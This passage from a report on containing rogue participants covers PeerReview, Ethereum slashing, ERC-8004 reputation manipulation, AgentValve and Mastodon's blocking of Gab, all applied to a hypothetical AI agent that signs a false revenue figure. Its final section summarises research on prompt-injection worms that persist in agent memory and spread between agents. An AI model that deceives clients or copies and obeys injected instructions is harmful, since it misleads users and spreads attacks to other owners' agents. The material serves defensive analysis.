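*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), an older system designed for networks whose computers belong to different organisations, avoids false accusations by accepting only proof. Each node keeps a log of its own messages and links the entries with fingerprints like those in the Verified Execution Trace. Whenever it sends or acknowledges a message, it signs the log's current fingerprint, which commits it to everything logged so far.

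Several other nodes serve as the node's witnesses. They regularly request its log, feed the recorded inputs into a reference copy of its software and compare the outputs with those in the log. If an output differs, the witnesses have proof of a fault, and every other node can check that proof for itself.

Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server with 10 units of storage that grants 5 units to one client and 8 to another. Each client sees a correct reply. The server could try to hide the conflict by keeping a separate log for each client. But the clients pass its signed fingerprints on to the witnesses, who demand a single log containing both grants, and the server cannot produce one that follows the rules.

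PeerReview distinguishes exposed nodes, which have been proven to misbehave, from suspected nodes, which have failed to answer. Honest nodes can refuse to deal with a suspected node until it responds, which ends the suspicion. No central authority has to order this quarantine.

Witnesses also help with the dispute over whether C sent a bad message or D is lying. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* calls such disputes "he-said-she-said situations". Under PeerReview, a sender that gets no acknowledgment gives the message to the receiver's witnesses. The witnesses check the signature and forward the message. If the receiver still does not acknowledge it, they suspect the receiver, because they know the message was valid. Laws and colleagues have no witnesses during the task, so their auditor can only blame the link.

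In one test, three faulty nodes in an e-mail network claimed that an object they were storing did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply. The other nodes then treated them as if they had left the network, restored the object from an archive and answered later requests correctly.

PeerReview never exposes a correct node or leaves one under suspicion forever. If a fault affects a correct node, PeerReview eventually exposes at least one faulty node or keeps it under lasting suspicion. That node may be an accomplice that passed on the effects of the fault rather than the node that caused it.

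These guarantees require software that always gives the same output for the same input. PeerReview can handle programs that use random numbers if the log records the random seed. But replaying a language-model agent would also require its model, private instructions and memory, and a rival owner is as unlikely to hand these over as the model's activations.

Even an exact replay would show only that C ran its software faithfully, but the software may have misread the table. Haeberlen and colleagues give the similar example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log can be in perfect order, and only another station or a satellite image would reveal the error. Laws and colleagues replace replay with a language model's judgement, which can catch such errors when the record contains the necessary facts, but this gives up PeerReview's protection against false accusations.

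Witnesses also add traffic. With five per node, average traffic in the e-mail network rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that a network in which 10 per cent of nodes are faulty could grow to about 130 nodes if it had to catch every detectable fault, or to more than 10,000 if it accepted a tiny chance of missing one. Owners may also be tempted to leave the checking to others. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) presents a successor for networks with selfish nodes.

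### Whom the network still has to trust

The Verified Execution Trace's guarantees assume that rogue agents do not collude. Suppose A is honest and passes a task to B, which passes it to C, and C drops it. If B and C collude, B can hide its message to C. The longest chain the auditor can find then ends with A's message to B, so it blames A and B instead of C. The language model will not correct this, because it is instructed to look for a single adversary.

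Users must be honest too, because the auditor relies on them to start the chain correctly and to report whether an answer arrived. Everyone also depends on a public list that ties each key to an agent. Without it, C could return with a new key and name.

A signature proves which key signed a message but not who caused it to be sent. If a hidden instruction in a document takes over C, the record still shows C as the sender. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents with different owners, keeps each agent's key in a protected part of the computer that the agent's program cannot read. An attacker who takes over the model then cannot rewrite what C signed earlier, so the record remains reliable up to the takeover.

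In *AUDITA* (2026), a designated recorder keeps the signed messages. The paper treats the holder of a valid key as responsible for any malicious content signed with it. It also assumes that all influence passes through the record. If someone gave C an instruction by another route, an auditor who has only the record cannot find it.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method for identifying which agent wrote which passage of a finished text, even when no log exists. The method also needs a trusted auditor, who holds a registry of the agents' keys. In the financial report, it might show that C wrote the sentence with the revenue figure.

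The auditor that Laws and colleagues propose centralizes knowledge, because it sees every step of a task that no participant could follow in full while it was running. It is otherwise less centralized than a marketplace operator, since it handles one task at a time and cannot stop messages or remove agents. Anyone with the chain can repeat the cryptographic checks. A user who doubts the language model's verdict can ask another model, but no rule determines which is right if the two disagree.

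Firms also have to accept that others will read their work. Each agent receives the complete chain up to its own step, so D's owner would see the results of A, B and C, and the auditor would see every agent's results. The firms could leave confidential material out of their messages, but the auditor would then have less to compare C's figure against.

Above all, the language model reads the record and gives its verdict only after the task is complete, although full checking of the chain can stop some tampering as it happens. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that accountability alone is not enough when a fault does irreversible harm, as when a cash machine pays out money it should not. If the client has already invested because of the false revenue figure, an audit can trace the figure to C, but the client will still have to recover the money from C's owner.

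## Ethereum's deposits and the expulsion of validators

Anyone who wants to help run the Ethereum blockchain must first lock up a deposit, which avoids the difficulty of recovering money from an offender later. Members who provably break certain rules lose some or all of their deposit, and the network's software then expels them without a decision by any central operator.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend one block of transactions at a time. The members that extend Ethereum's ledger are called validators. Each validator deposits at least 32 ETH, the network's currency, and may then propose blocks when its turn comes and vote on blocks that others propose. It signs every proposal and vote with its own key and earns rewards for taking part. One company can run thousands of validators.

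Validators vote on checkpoints, which mark the state of the ledger once per epoch (6.4 minutes). A checkpoint becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the stake (the total of all active deposits) support it. Ethereum can therefore withstand rogue validators with less than a third of the stake. The Byzantine generals problem has the same threshold, but it is a share of the nodes rather than of the money deposited.

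### Offences that two signatures prove

Each vote names a source checkpoint and a later target checkpoint. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's handbook on Ethereum, a validator commits an offence if it does one of three things:

1. It proposes two different blocks for the same place in the chain.
2. It casts two different votes for the same target.
3. It casts a vote that surrounds another of its votes, with an earlier source and a later target. For example, a vote from checkpoint 10 to checkpoint 13 surrounds one from 11 to 12.

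All three are forms of equivocation. A version of the ledger needs the votes of two-thirds of the stake to become final. If two contradictory versions both became final, validators with at least one-third of the stake must have voted for both, and their signatures would identify them.

The punishment is called slashing. Anyone can search the public votes for a contradiction, but the evidence takes effect only when a validator includes it in a block. The other nodes can then all check the two signatures. The validator that proposes the block receives 1/4,096 of the offender's balance. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* explains that the reward is small so that people do not flood the network with false reports.

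Ethereum's code also allows a separate reward for whoever finds the evidence, but the network doesn't use it, because a proposer could copy the evidence and claim the reward. As eth2book points out, enough volunteers search for offences anyway, and the network needs only one. That volunteer can convince everybody with two short messages, whereas PeerReview's witnesses had to replay a node's whole log.

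### A penalty that grows when many fail together

Ethereum's *Electra* sets out the rules in force since the Pectra upgrade of May 2025. A slashed validator goes through four steps:

1. It immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, or about 0.008 ETH if it deposited 32. Before Pectra, it would have lost 1 ETH.
2. It joins the queue of validators leaving the network. While it waits, the other nodes reject its blocks and penalise it as if it had stopped voting.
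3. About 18 days later, it pays a correlation penalty, which depends on how much other stake the network slashed in the same period.
4. After about 36 days, if the exit queue is not too long, its owner can withdraw whatever is left.

The correlation penalty is

B × min(1, 3S/T),

where B is the validator's balance, S is the total stake slashed in the 18 days before and the 18 days after the offence, and T is the total active stake. If validators with 1 per cent of the stake are slashed, each validator with 32 ETH pays 32 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.96 ETH. If the share is one-third, each pays 32 × 3 × 1/3 = 32 ETH, its entire deposit.

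*Beyond the Basics*, a guide from the validator operator Figment, puts the penalties for missed votes during the 36 days at about 0.05 ETH. The table shows the total losses for a validator with 32 ETH.

| Share of stake slashed | Initial penalty | Correlation penalty | Missed votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One validator alone | 0.008 ETH | almost 0 | 0.05 ETH | about 0.06 ETH |
| 1% | 0.008 ETH | 0.96 ETH | 0.05 ETH | about 1.02 ETH |
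| One-third or more | 0.008 ETH | everything left | – | 32 ETH |

An isolated offence is probably a mistake and can't do much harm, so the penalty is small. An attack on the ledger would need a third of the stake and would cost the attackers all of it. The formula also gives owners a reason to avoid sharing software or a data centre with many others, since they could lose more if they all failed together. But the penalty doesn't depend on intent, so if a bug in popular software made a third of the stake equivocate, honest owners would also lose their entire deposits.

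### Silent validators

A validator that stops voting leaves no contradictory signatures, and it may only have lost its internet connection. Normally it forgoes rewards and pays small penalties. But if validators with more than a third of the stake stop voting, the rest cannot reach the two-thirds needed to finalize a new checkpoint. After four epochs without a final checkpoint, Ethereum starts the inactivity leak, which gradually reduces the deposits of inactive validators.

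eth2book's *Inactivity leak* gives the details. During a leak, each validator has a score that rises by 4 for every epoch in which it fails to vote correctly and on time, and falls by 1 for every epoch in which it does. With a score of s and a balance of B, it loses

sB/(4 × 2²⁴)

per epoch. A validator that stays offline for t epochs reaches a score of 4t, so it loses more in each epoch than in the one before. One that votes at least 80 per cent of the time keeps its score near zero and loses almost nothing.

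Suppose validators with 40 per cent of the stake go offline. The other validators will hold two-thirds of the remaining stake once the offline validators have lost a quarter of theirs, reducing it from 40 to 30 per cent of the original total, which takes about 3,100 epochs, or two weeks. A validator that started with 32 ETH and remains offline is expelled after almost three weeks, when it has lost about half its deposit. The leak first started on the main network in May 2023, when finality was delayed for nine epochs, or about an hour.

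The leak can also penalise honest validators that others can't reach. If a broken connection splits the network in two for weeks, each half receives nothing from the other and drains the other's deposits on its own copy of the ledger. The two halves can eventually finalise incompatible histories. *Inactivity Leak unveiled* describes this as favouring continued operation over safety, and adds that Byzantine validators can hasten the loss of safety.

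### Almost every known case was a mistake

By June 2026, Ethereum had slashed 573 validators in 151 events, the largest involving 77 validators, according to Rated's *Slashings*. Independent individuals ran 227 of the slashed validators. For comparison, CryptoNinjas' *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue Hits 439K ETH After DeFi Exploit Sparks Rush* reported more than 900,000 active validators and a total stake of about 38.6 million ETH in spring 2026.

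Rated's figures don't include causes. eth2book says that, as far as anyone can tell, all slashings but one happened because an operator ran the same validator keys on two machines, perhaps to have a backup. If both machines are online, they may sign different votes. In the exception, a validator attacked a relay, a service that passes finished blocks to proposers. The book's claim is an overall judgement rather than a case-by-case count, but it suggests that attacks account for a tiny share of slashings.

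SSV, a system that lets several operators run an Ethereum validator together, had two incidents on 10 September 2025. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that Ethereum slashed one SSV validator at 11:51 UTC and 39 more about an hour and a half later. By 13:25, SSV Labs had established that all 39 belonged to the same cluster. It contacted their owner, Ankr, which shut down the affected operators at 13:45. Two hours later, Ankr confirmed that it had mistakenly started a second copy of the validators outside SSV during maintenance.

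SSV Labs had not yet found the cause of the first incident. Its logs showed only one of the two conflicting signatures, so the other must have come from somewhere else. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) attributed the day's slashings to operator error, not faulty software. If each of the 39 validators had 32 ETH and the total stake was 38.6 million ETH, this cluster added only about 0.003 ETH to each validator's correlation penalty.

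The signatures proved that each validator had broken a rule, but people had to use private logs to find out why. Slashing has a precision of practically 100 per cent if a "rogue" is any validator that equivocates, whatever the reason, but below 1 per cent if a rogue is a deliberate attacker, since only one of the 151 events was a known attack. The low precision is acceptable because an isolated mistake costs the owner little, and the owner can return with a new key and deposit.

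Ethereum's record provides less evidence of how well slashing works against a serious attack. The threat of losing a deposit may have deterred attackers, but nobody has tested slashing with a large share of the stake. If each had 32 ETH, all 573 slashed validators together would have held about 0.05 per cent of the current stake.

### Why a deposit limits Sybil attacks

The computer scientist John Douceur described the Sybil attack in 2002. If registration is free and every node has one vote, an attacker can add 50 false nodes to 100 honest ones. The network then has 150 nodes, but it would need 151 to withstand 50 rogues. The attack takes little more than registering 50 times.

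Anyone with enough ETH can register many validators, but splitting a deposit among them adds no voting power. Someone with 20,480 ETH has the same voting power with 640 validators of 32 ETH each as with ten of 2,048 ETH each, the maximum per validator since the Pectra upgrade.

If the 38.6 million ETH already staked all belonged to honest validators, an attacker with no stake would need to deposit another 19.3 million to control a third of the enlarged total. Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* valued 523,000 ETH at $1.4 billion, and at that price the attacker's deposits would cost about $52 billion. Ethereum also admits at most 256 ETH of new stake per epoch, so staking it all would take about eleven months, even with no one else in the queue. If the attack required equivocation, the attacker would then lose the deposits.

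One objection to this system is that it gives wealthy owners more influence. Ethereum weights votes by balance and selects proposers in proportion to it, so these owners also collect more of the rewards. According to Rated, the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance and Coinbase together run about 140,000 validators, roughly 15 per cent of all validators. Slashing penalizes large owners in proportion to their stake if they equivocate, but it does not reduce the influence of those who follow the rules. A group that controlled most of the stake might also be able to keep evidence against itself out of the ledger.

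Concentration also matters when no one intends harm. In October 2026, Protos reported that MetaMask, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, had begun withdrawing 17,000 validators after a security incident. Rewards from 18 of them, worth less than $1,000 in total, had gone to an unknown account. The withdrawal lengthened the queue for leaving the network from three and a half days to almost two weeks. Slashed validators use the same queue, so many honest validators leaving at once can delay their formal exit, although other nodes already reject the slashed validators' blocks.

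### What a deposit could secure among AI agents

Suppose C's owner deposits $10,000 before C joins the four-firm chain. If C signs two contradictory revenue figures, a program can confiscate the deposit. But if C signs the same false figure for everyone, its signatures don't contradict each other, and the other firms may have to trust whoever has access to the confidential filing to judge the case.

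Most harmful acts by an agent are of this second kind. Bad advice, a deleted file or a leaked document does not contradict anything the agent signed before. The MetaMask case shows the same limit on Ethereum, because sending a reward to the wrong account is not equivocation, so it is not slashable. A network of agents can add other rules that a program can check, such as a signed spending limit. For everything else it needs a judge, and the judge's mistakes can lead to honest owners losing their deposits. If the network relied on the detectors that flag mostly honest agents when rogues are rare, most of the deposits it confiscated would belong to honest owners.

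Even equivocation is harder to define for language-model agents. A validator's software should never sign two votes for the same target, but a language model may well answer the same question in two ways. Owners may also run several copies of an agent under one key, as Ankr accidentally did with its validators. The rules would have to specify which statements are binding, such as the final revenue figure in a report, and leave the agent free to revise drafts.

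The deposit must also be larger than what the agent could gain by cheating. A deposit large enough to deter fraud in million-dollar deals may keep small firms out of the market, while a rich owner can treat a smaller deposit as a cost of doing business. A deposit does little to deter an attacker who has taken over someone else's agent, because the owner loses the money. That risk does give owners a reason to protect their agents.

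### ERC-8004: registration without a deposit

The most developed attempt to bring Ethereum's methods to AI agents is ERC-8004, which De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed as a standard for agents that have no reason to trust one another yet. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and has three parts:

1. The Identity Registry gives every agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services.
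2. The Reputation Registry stores ratings from the agent's clients.
3. The Validation Registry is meant to record independent checks of the agent's work, for example by validators that put up a deposit and repeat the task.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, doesn't require a deposit for registration. It acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible and leaves slashing to whoever provides the checks. The draft also required agents to authorise clients before a client could rate them. The deployed version dropped this requirement, so any account can rate an agent except its owner or an operator the owner has appointed.

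*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings on Ethereum and two related blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. Most of the registered agents were placeholders. The table shows the results for each blockchain.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
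| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers' | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of lifting an agent's average above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. This suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because a platform may also fund accounts for unrelated users. Other evidence also suggests coordination. At least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, and some groups of reviewers gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little use.

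Ratings are cheap to manipulate because the registry calculates a plain average. If an agent has ten ratings with an average of 70, 20 perfect scores raise it to 90, and would cost about five cents on Base. An attacker can shift the average even more with an extreme number, since the registry accepts values far outside 0 to 100. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

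If peers quarantined agents with low scores, a rogue could therefore get an honest competitor cut off for less than a cent. A median would resist single extreme values, as W-MSR's filter does, but not a large number of Sybil reviewers. Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed average, a cap on the influence of accounts with the same funder, and proof that a reviewer dealt with the agent. They also suggest requiring reviewers to put up a stake that they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating, though somebody would again have to decide who is right.

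The Validation Registry comes closest to Ethereum's approach, since it could support checks backed by deposits. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on any of the three main networks, so the evidence so far covers only identities and ratings.

### Limited trust in place of a deposit

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that owners had registered more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain-based markets by October 2026. It proposes a way to limit how much money honest agents can lose to Sybils without requiring a deposit from every agent. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment can go ahead only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller.

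Suppose honest agents have two links to agents that a rogue controls, each with a limit of $10. The rogue can create thousands of identities and have them trust each other with any amount, but every payment they receive from an honest agent must use one of the two links. Honest agents therefore never have more than $20 at risk at once. A payment reserves trust on each link along its route. If the buyer is satisfied, the trust becomes available again; otherwise it is permanently lost. A seller that keeps cheating gradually loses access to honest buyers without anyone ordering a quarantine.

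In simulations with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the amount at risk stayed within this limit. It cost between $0.04 and $0.21 to admit a common payment. However, the network has to start from agents that everyone considers honest. A malicious buyer can also use up trust between honest agents by leaving false complaints. To do so, it must first pay honest sellers, and the damage cannot exceed a fixed multiple of what it paid them.

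AgentValve limits only the payments. D might pay C one dollar for the revenue figure, and the client could still lose a million dollars by investing based on it.

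## Gab and the Mastodon servers that cut it off

Ethereum's software expels an offender for everyone at once. Most networks have no such mechanism, so each member has to cut off an offender separately. In July 2019, many Mastodon server operators cut off Gab, a social network popular with the far right, in this way.

Mastodon is free software for running a social media site that resembles Twitter. The German developer Eugen Rochko released it in 2016, and by July 2019 an unofficial directory listed about 2,500 servers, according to The Verge's *Mastodon was built to be a kinder, more decentralized version of Twitter* (2019). Each server's administrator sets its rules. Most moderators are volunteers, as *Federating Governance* (2026) notes.

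### How one server blocks another

Mastodon servers exchange posts through a shared protocol called ActivityPub. If Ana has an account on server A and follows Ben on server B, then B sends Ben's posts to A, where Ana can read and answer them. If Ben harasses Ana, only B's administrator can delete his posts from B or close his account (Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw, 2024, *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*). A's administrator can try to persuade B's administrator to act, ignore the problem, or filter or block B.

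A block applies to everyone on B, including people who have done nothing wrong. The two servers stop exchanging posts, and Mastodon deletes A's records of B, so Ana and Ben no longer follow each other. They usually receive no direct notice. If A's administrator lifts the block, Ana and Ben have to follow each other again. Administrators can also take milder steps. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Common Abuses on Mastodon* describes one, which is to accept a server's text but not store its images.

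An administrator can block a server without anyone's consent, and the block protects the administrator's own users even if no one else blocks that server. But it doesn't affect the blocked server's connections to the rest of the network.

### Gab arrives and administrators respond

Gab presented itself as a defender of free speech and allowed almost anything legal in the United States. In 2018, a man posted an anti-Semitic message there just before he killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. By May 2019, Apple and Google had removed Gab's app from their stores. That month, Gab announced that it would switch to Mastodon's software so that its members could use existing Mastodon apps "whether Apple and Google like it or not", as quoted in *Gab Will Become a Mastodon Fork* (2019). It completed the switch on 4 July, according to the Free Speech Project's *Google blocks social-media app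 Gab from Play Store, citing hate speech*.

Rochko could not stop Gab from using the software, because its licence allows anyone to run and modify it. One user asked him to build a ban on Gab into Mastodon so that every server would cut it off automatically. Rochko told The Verge that he did not have that kind of control over a decentralized network. The licence would also have let any administrator who disagreed remove the ban.

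Each administrator therefore decided separately whether to block Gab. In a statement that month, Mastodon (2019) wrote that "most servers" were already blocking it, including mastodon.social, which Rochko ran. The later version, Rochko's *Gab switches to Mastodon's code* (2019), says only that "many" had done so. Rochko also told The Verge that all the administrators he knew had blocked Gab. None of these statements includes a count, and the administrators Rochko knew were probably more likely than others to share his view. The evidence suggests that blocking was widespread, but it doesn't establish what share of servers blocked Gab.

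Some harm still reached other servers. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) describes Gab's server as "rapidly spreading hate speech" to them when it joined the network. By 12 July, one administrator had told The Verge that users were reporting more harassment, while the administrators of another prominent server had noticed no activity from Gab.

App developers could put more direct pressure on Gab, since it had adopted Mastodon largely for the apps. Four of the six major apps on Mastodon's website blocked Gab in some way. Tusky and Toot!, for example, refused to let users log in to it. Amaroq's developer blocked Gab to avoid breaking Apple's rules, so this part of the quarantine resulted partly from a central authority's rules. Fedilab's developer blocked Gab at first, then lifted the block and said that administrators should make such decisions. Gab's members could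 use Fedilab or a web browser, and Gab had apparently returned to Google's store by 10 July.

Gab kept running throughout. It did not rely on other Mastodon servers for hosting or payments, and it brought its own members, who could still talk to one another. It claimed more than a million accounts, about three times as many as mastodon.social, although Rochko pointed out that nobody knew how many were still active. Gab also said that more than 25 service providers, app stores and payment processors had banned it over the years, and The Independent reported that it stayed online by building its own hosting.

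Gab later stopped exchanging posts with other servers altogether, according to Sacra's *Mastodon Forks Become Closed Platforms*. The date and reasons are unclear, so this is weak evidence that the blocks drove Gab out. In October 2021, more than two years after the switch, Gab was still running a modified version of Mastodon's code, and Mastodon's lawyers were demanding that it comply with the licence.

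### What a block changes

Colglazier and colleagues measured the effects of ordinary blocks between servers running Mastodon or Pleroma, a compatible program. They checked servers' public blocklists every day during 2021 and 2022 and collected about 104 million posts. After removing unsuitable cases, they had 214 blocks. They studied active accounts whose owners had replied to someone on the other server before the block, 258 on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers.

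Users might have posted less for other reasons, so the researchers matched each account with a similar one that no block had affected. The accounts in each pair had posted and replied about equally often, had replied to people on a similar number of other servers, and belonged to servers of similar size. If the affected accounts' activity fell more than their matches' did, the block was probably the cause. The table shows the median number of posts per account.

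| Accounts | Week before the block | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| On blocked servers | 18.5 | 13 |
| Their matches | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| On blocking servers | 17 | 13 |
| Their matches | 15 | 13 |

Using data from the 13 weeks before the block and the 13 weeks after it, Colglazier and colleagues estimated that affected accounts on the blocked servers posted about 21 per cent less because of it, with an uncertainty range of about 11 to 31 per cent. They found no clear effect on the blocking servers, but their data are compatible with anything from a 22 per cent fall to a 7 per cent rise. The study therefore suggests that the block reduced posting less on the blocking servers, but it doesn't rule out a reduction there.

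The researchers also scored posts for toxicity with Perspective, a program that estimates how likely a comment is to seem rude or disrespectful, and found no detectable change on either side. A block thus seems to reduce how much people on the blocked server post, but not how toxic their posts are. It protects the blocking server's users by cutting the connection, while the remaining posts still reach everyone else. Some people may also have posted less because they had moved to another server, which the study did not track. From there, they could contact the blocking server's users again.

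These results may not apply to a quarantine as broad as Gab's. The researchers left out accounts that had lost contacts through blocks on more than one day, and many Gab users would have fallen into that group. Losing contact with many servers might discourage people much more than losing contact with one.

*On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues, 2026) examines the combined effect of many blocks. The study followed 5,413 servers from August 2023 to July 2024. About 932 of them blocked others, and about 4,848 were blocked. On an average day, the blocklists contained about 45,000 blocks. Individual servers came and went, but the overall pattern stayed stable over periods of a few weeks, even though nobody coordinated it.

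The researchers conclude that these separate decisions effectively isolate servers that violate common norms. Their evidence comes from a simulation in which messages spread through the links between users who follow one another. When messages passed as easily as possible within each group, one that started among the mostly blocked servers reached about 80 per cent of that group, so quarantined servers can remain well connected to each other. Messages crossed between the groups less easily, partly because the model let a server accept a message from the other group only if a large enough share of its neighbours already had it. Crossing remained difficult even when the researchers turned every block into an open link, so the blocks explain only part of the separation.

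### Who writes the shared blocklists

Few volunteers have time to investigate thousands of servers, so many rely on blocklists that others publish. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, compared five popular lists and interviewed 12 people, nearly all of them Mastodon moderators. They also examined 1,807 servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published their own blocklists, and only 169 gave reasons. Spam was the most common reason, but 40 servers gave Facebook or its owner, Meta, as a reason for a block, so a server can be listed because of who owns it.

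The people behind the shared lists use different rules:

- One person maintains Seirdy Tier-0. A server normally has to appear on at least 15 of 27 source lists, but the maintainer doesn't disclose which lists these are and can make exceptions.
- IFTAS, an organisation that supports volunteer moderators, maintains CARIAD. It includes servers that at least 51 per cent of its sources block, after a manual review.
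- Garden Fence combines the blocks of a server called sunny.garden with those of others that its maintainers don't name. They acknowledge a bias towards English-language sources.

A program called FediCheck can copy CARIAD's blocks to a server automatically. Four of the interviewees used it, and one explained that a small server's team had no time to do the work by hand. FediBlockHole lets administrators subscribe to the blocklists of servers they trust. Administrators can still override individual blocks, but they have to notice a mistake first. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted tools to record who made each block, when and why, and whether a server inherited it from someone else.

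Without such a record, copied mistakes can look like independent agreement. Suppose each of 27 administrators has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a particular honest server. If they decide independently, the chance that at least 15 of them block it is less than one in 100 million. But if ten of them copy the same list, and the list has the same 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance rises to about one in 450, because one mistake in the list supplies ten of the 15 votes and only five other administrators have to make it too. The same problem arises when several language-model agents run the same model and vote.

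Shared lists can also miss harm that the administrators they draw on do not recognise. One interviewee pointed out that CARIAD started from the blocks of the most-used servers, whose administrators may overlook abuse against minorities. Another feared that hostile users could use mass reports to get a marginalised community blocked. Shared lists therefore bring back a central point that an attacker can target or a biased maintainer can misuse, although each administrator can stop using a list at any time.

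Moderators disagreed about how serious a wrongful block is. One considered it a temporary loss of contact that somebody would report and an administrator could correct. Another called blocking a "serious responsibility" because it affects every user on both servers. The harm also depends on the size of the blocked server. Two moderators wanted to block mastodon.social because they thought its moderation was poor, but a block would have cut their users off from a huge number of people. The largest nodes may therefore be the hardest to quarantine, even when they cause the most trouble.

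### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The owners of AI agents could block a rogue agent in the same way, without an operator or a vote. But if B's owner kept supplying C with company filings, C could still sell its figures to firms outside the four-firm chain.

Gab was unusually easy to identify. It announced its plans seven weeks in advance, operated under a well-known name and published its members' posts publicly, so administrators did not need a detector. Gab also had little reason to hide, because its name attracted its members. Administrators could judge its posts by reading them, which D's owner can't do with C's revenue figure.

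People also had days to discuss whether to block Gab, whereas agents can exchange data or money within seconds.

Finally, a Mastodon username includes the name of the user's server, so an administrator can tell where a post came from. A revenue figure has no such label unless the agents keep signed records, so D could refuse all work from C and still receive the false 120 million from another agent that had bought it from C.

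## Messages that spread from agent to agent, and the time a quarantine has

The false revenue figure spreads only as far as firms choose to resell it. A message can spread much further if it includes an instruction to pass it on. Suppose an attacker hides such a message in a company filing. C reads the filing and, as instructed, copies the message into the work it sends to D, and D copies it into the finished report for the client's agent. C, D and their owners are all honest. Cutting off C now achieves little, because D already has the message and may send it to everyone it deals with.

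### How an honest agent becomes a carrier

A language model reads its owner's instructions and outsiders' text together and cannot reliably tell them apart. If an agent mistakes a stranger's instruction for its owner's, it will carry it out with whatever permissions it has. A lasting spread takes three steps:

1. The agent reads a message, web page or file that contains the instruction.
2. It saves the instruction in a file that it will read again later, such as its memory or its standing rules.
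3. In later work, it includes the instruction in what it sends to others, and each receiver may go through the same steps.

*Agent Smith* (2024), which *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites, claimed in its title that a single image can jailbreak a million agents (make them ignore their safety rules) "exponentially fast". If the number of affected agents started at one and doubled in every round of conversation, it would pass a million after 20 rounds.

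According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) showed an instruction spreading directly between language models in a connected group. Another early attack, Morris II, spread through e-mail assistants that automatically store incoming messages and consult them when writing new ones. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues point out in *Mind Viruses* (2026) that in attacks using this kind of memory, the software copies the instruction, so nobody has to persuade the agent to copy it. More recent experiments test whether agents will copy an instruction themselves.

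### How far the messages spread

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an attack first known as ClawWorm. It targets OpenClaw, a program that runs a personal agent on the user's own computer and has more than 40,000 active copies. An infected agent had up to three attempts to infect a new one through a web page, an add-on package or a direct message. In 63 per cent of 2,250 trials, the new agent stored the attack's instruction, obeyed it after a restart and passed it on. The rate ranged from 40 to 84 per cent across the five models. In a separate test, the researchers restarted infected agents five times, and the instruction remained after every restart.

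They also let the attack run for up to five hops, or transmissions from one agent to the next. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when agents recommended an infected package, but only 3.0 when they sent the instruction as a message. Each agent that wrote out the instruction changed it slightly, and it became vaguer and less authoritative as it spread.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) got a malicious instruction to spread from agent to agent over three hops, without any human action after the first message. This worked on each of three agent programs and also across different programs. Many agents wake at regular intervals to look for work, and this interval largely determines how fast the instruction spreads. They write that an attacker could compromise all reachable agents "within minutes" if the intervals are short, but they report no measured times.

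A malicious instruction can spread between agents that don't communicate directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated groups of people who each have a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants have no contact with one another, but their users exchange files. An assistant that had read a poisoned file passed the instruction on in the files it wrote later. In 36 simulated settings with 3 to 12 assistants, the attacker's goal reached an average of 38 per cent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98 per cent of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In larger runs with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, it reached 60 to 100 per cent of assistants, over chains of up to eight hops. The attacker's server helped the spread. Infected assistants sent it each new file, and it inserted a clean copy of the instruction.

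Papadopoulos and colleagues found more obstacles to spread. They built messages to spread an idea, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans, and tested them in teams of six programming agents and in chains of up to ten brief encounters. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Agents with a task to do were harder to infect and often did not pass the message on. The same methods failed when the message had to spread through posts on a simulated social network, partly because unrelated posts diluted it. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread ideas, but none was very successful.

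The evidence for large outbreaks therefore comes from laboratories, where researchers refined the attacks over many trials. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 test jobs to develop its attack on GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped a search against Grok 4.6, another recent model, after 571 jobs because of the cost, and it had not yet met their standard for success. Attacks on stronger models may thus be more expensive but still possible.

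### How quickly a quarantine has to act

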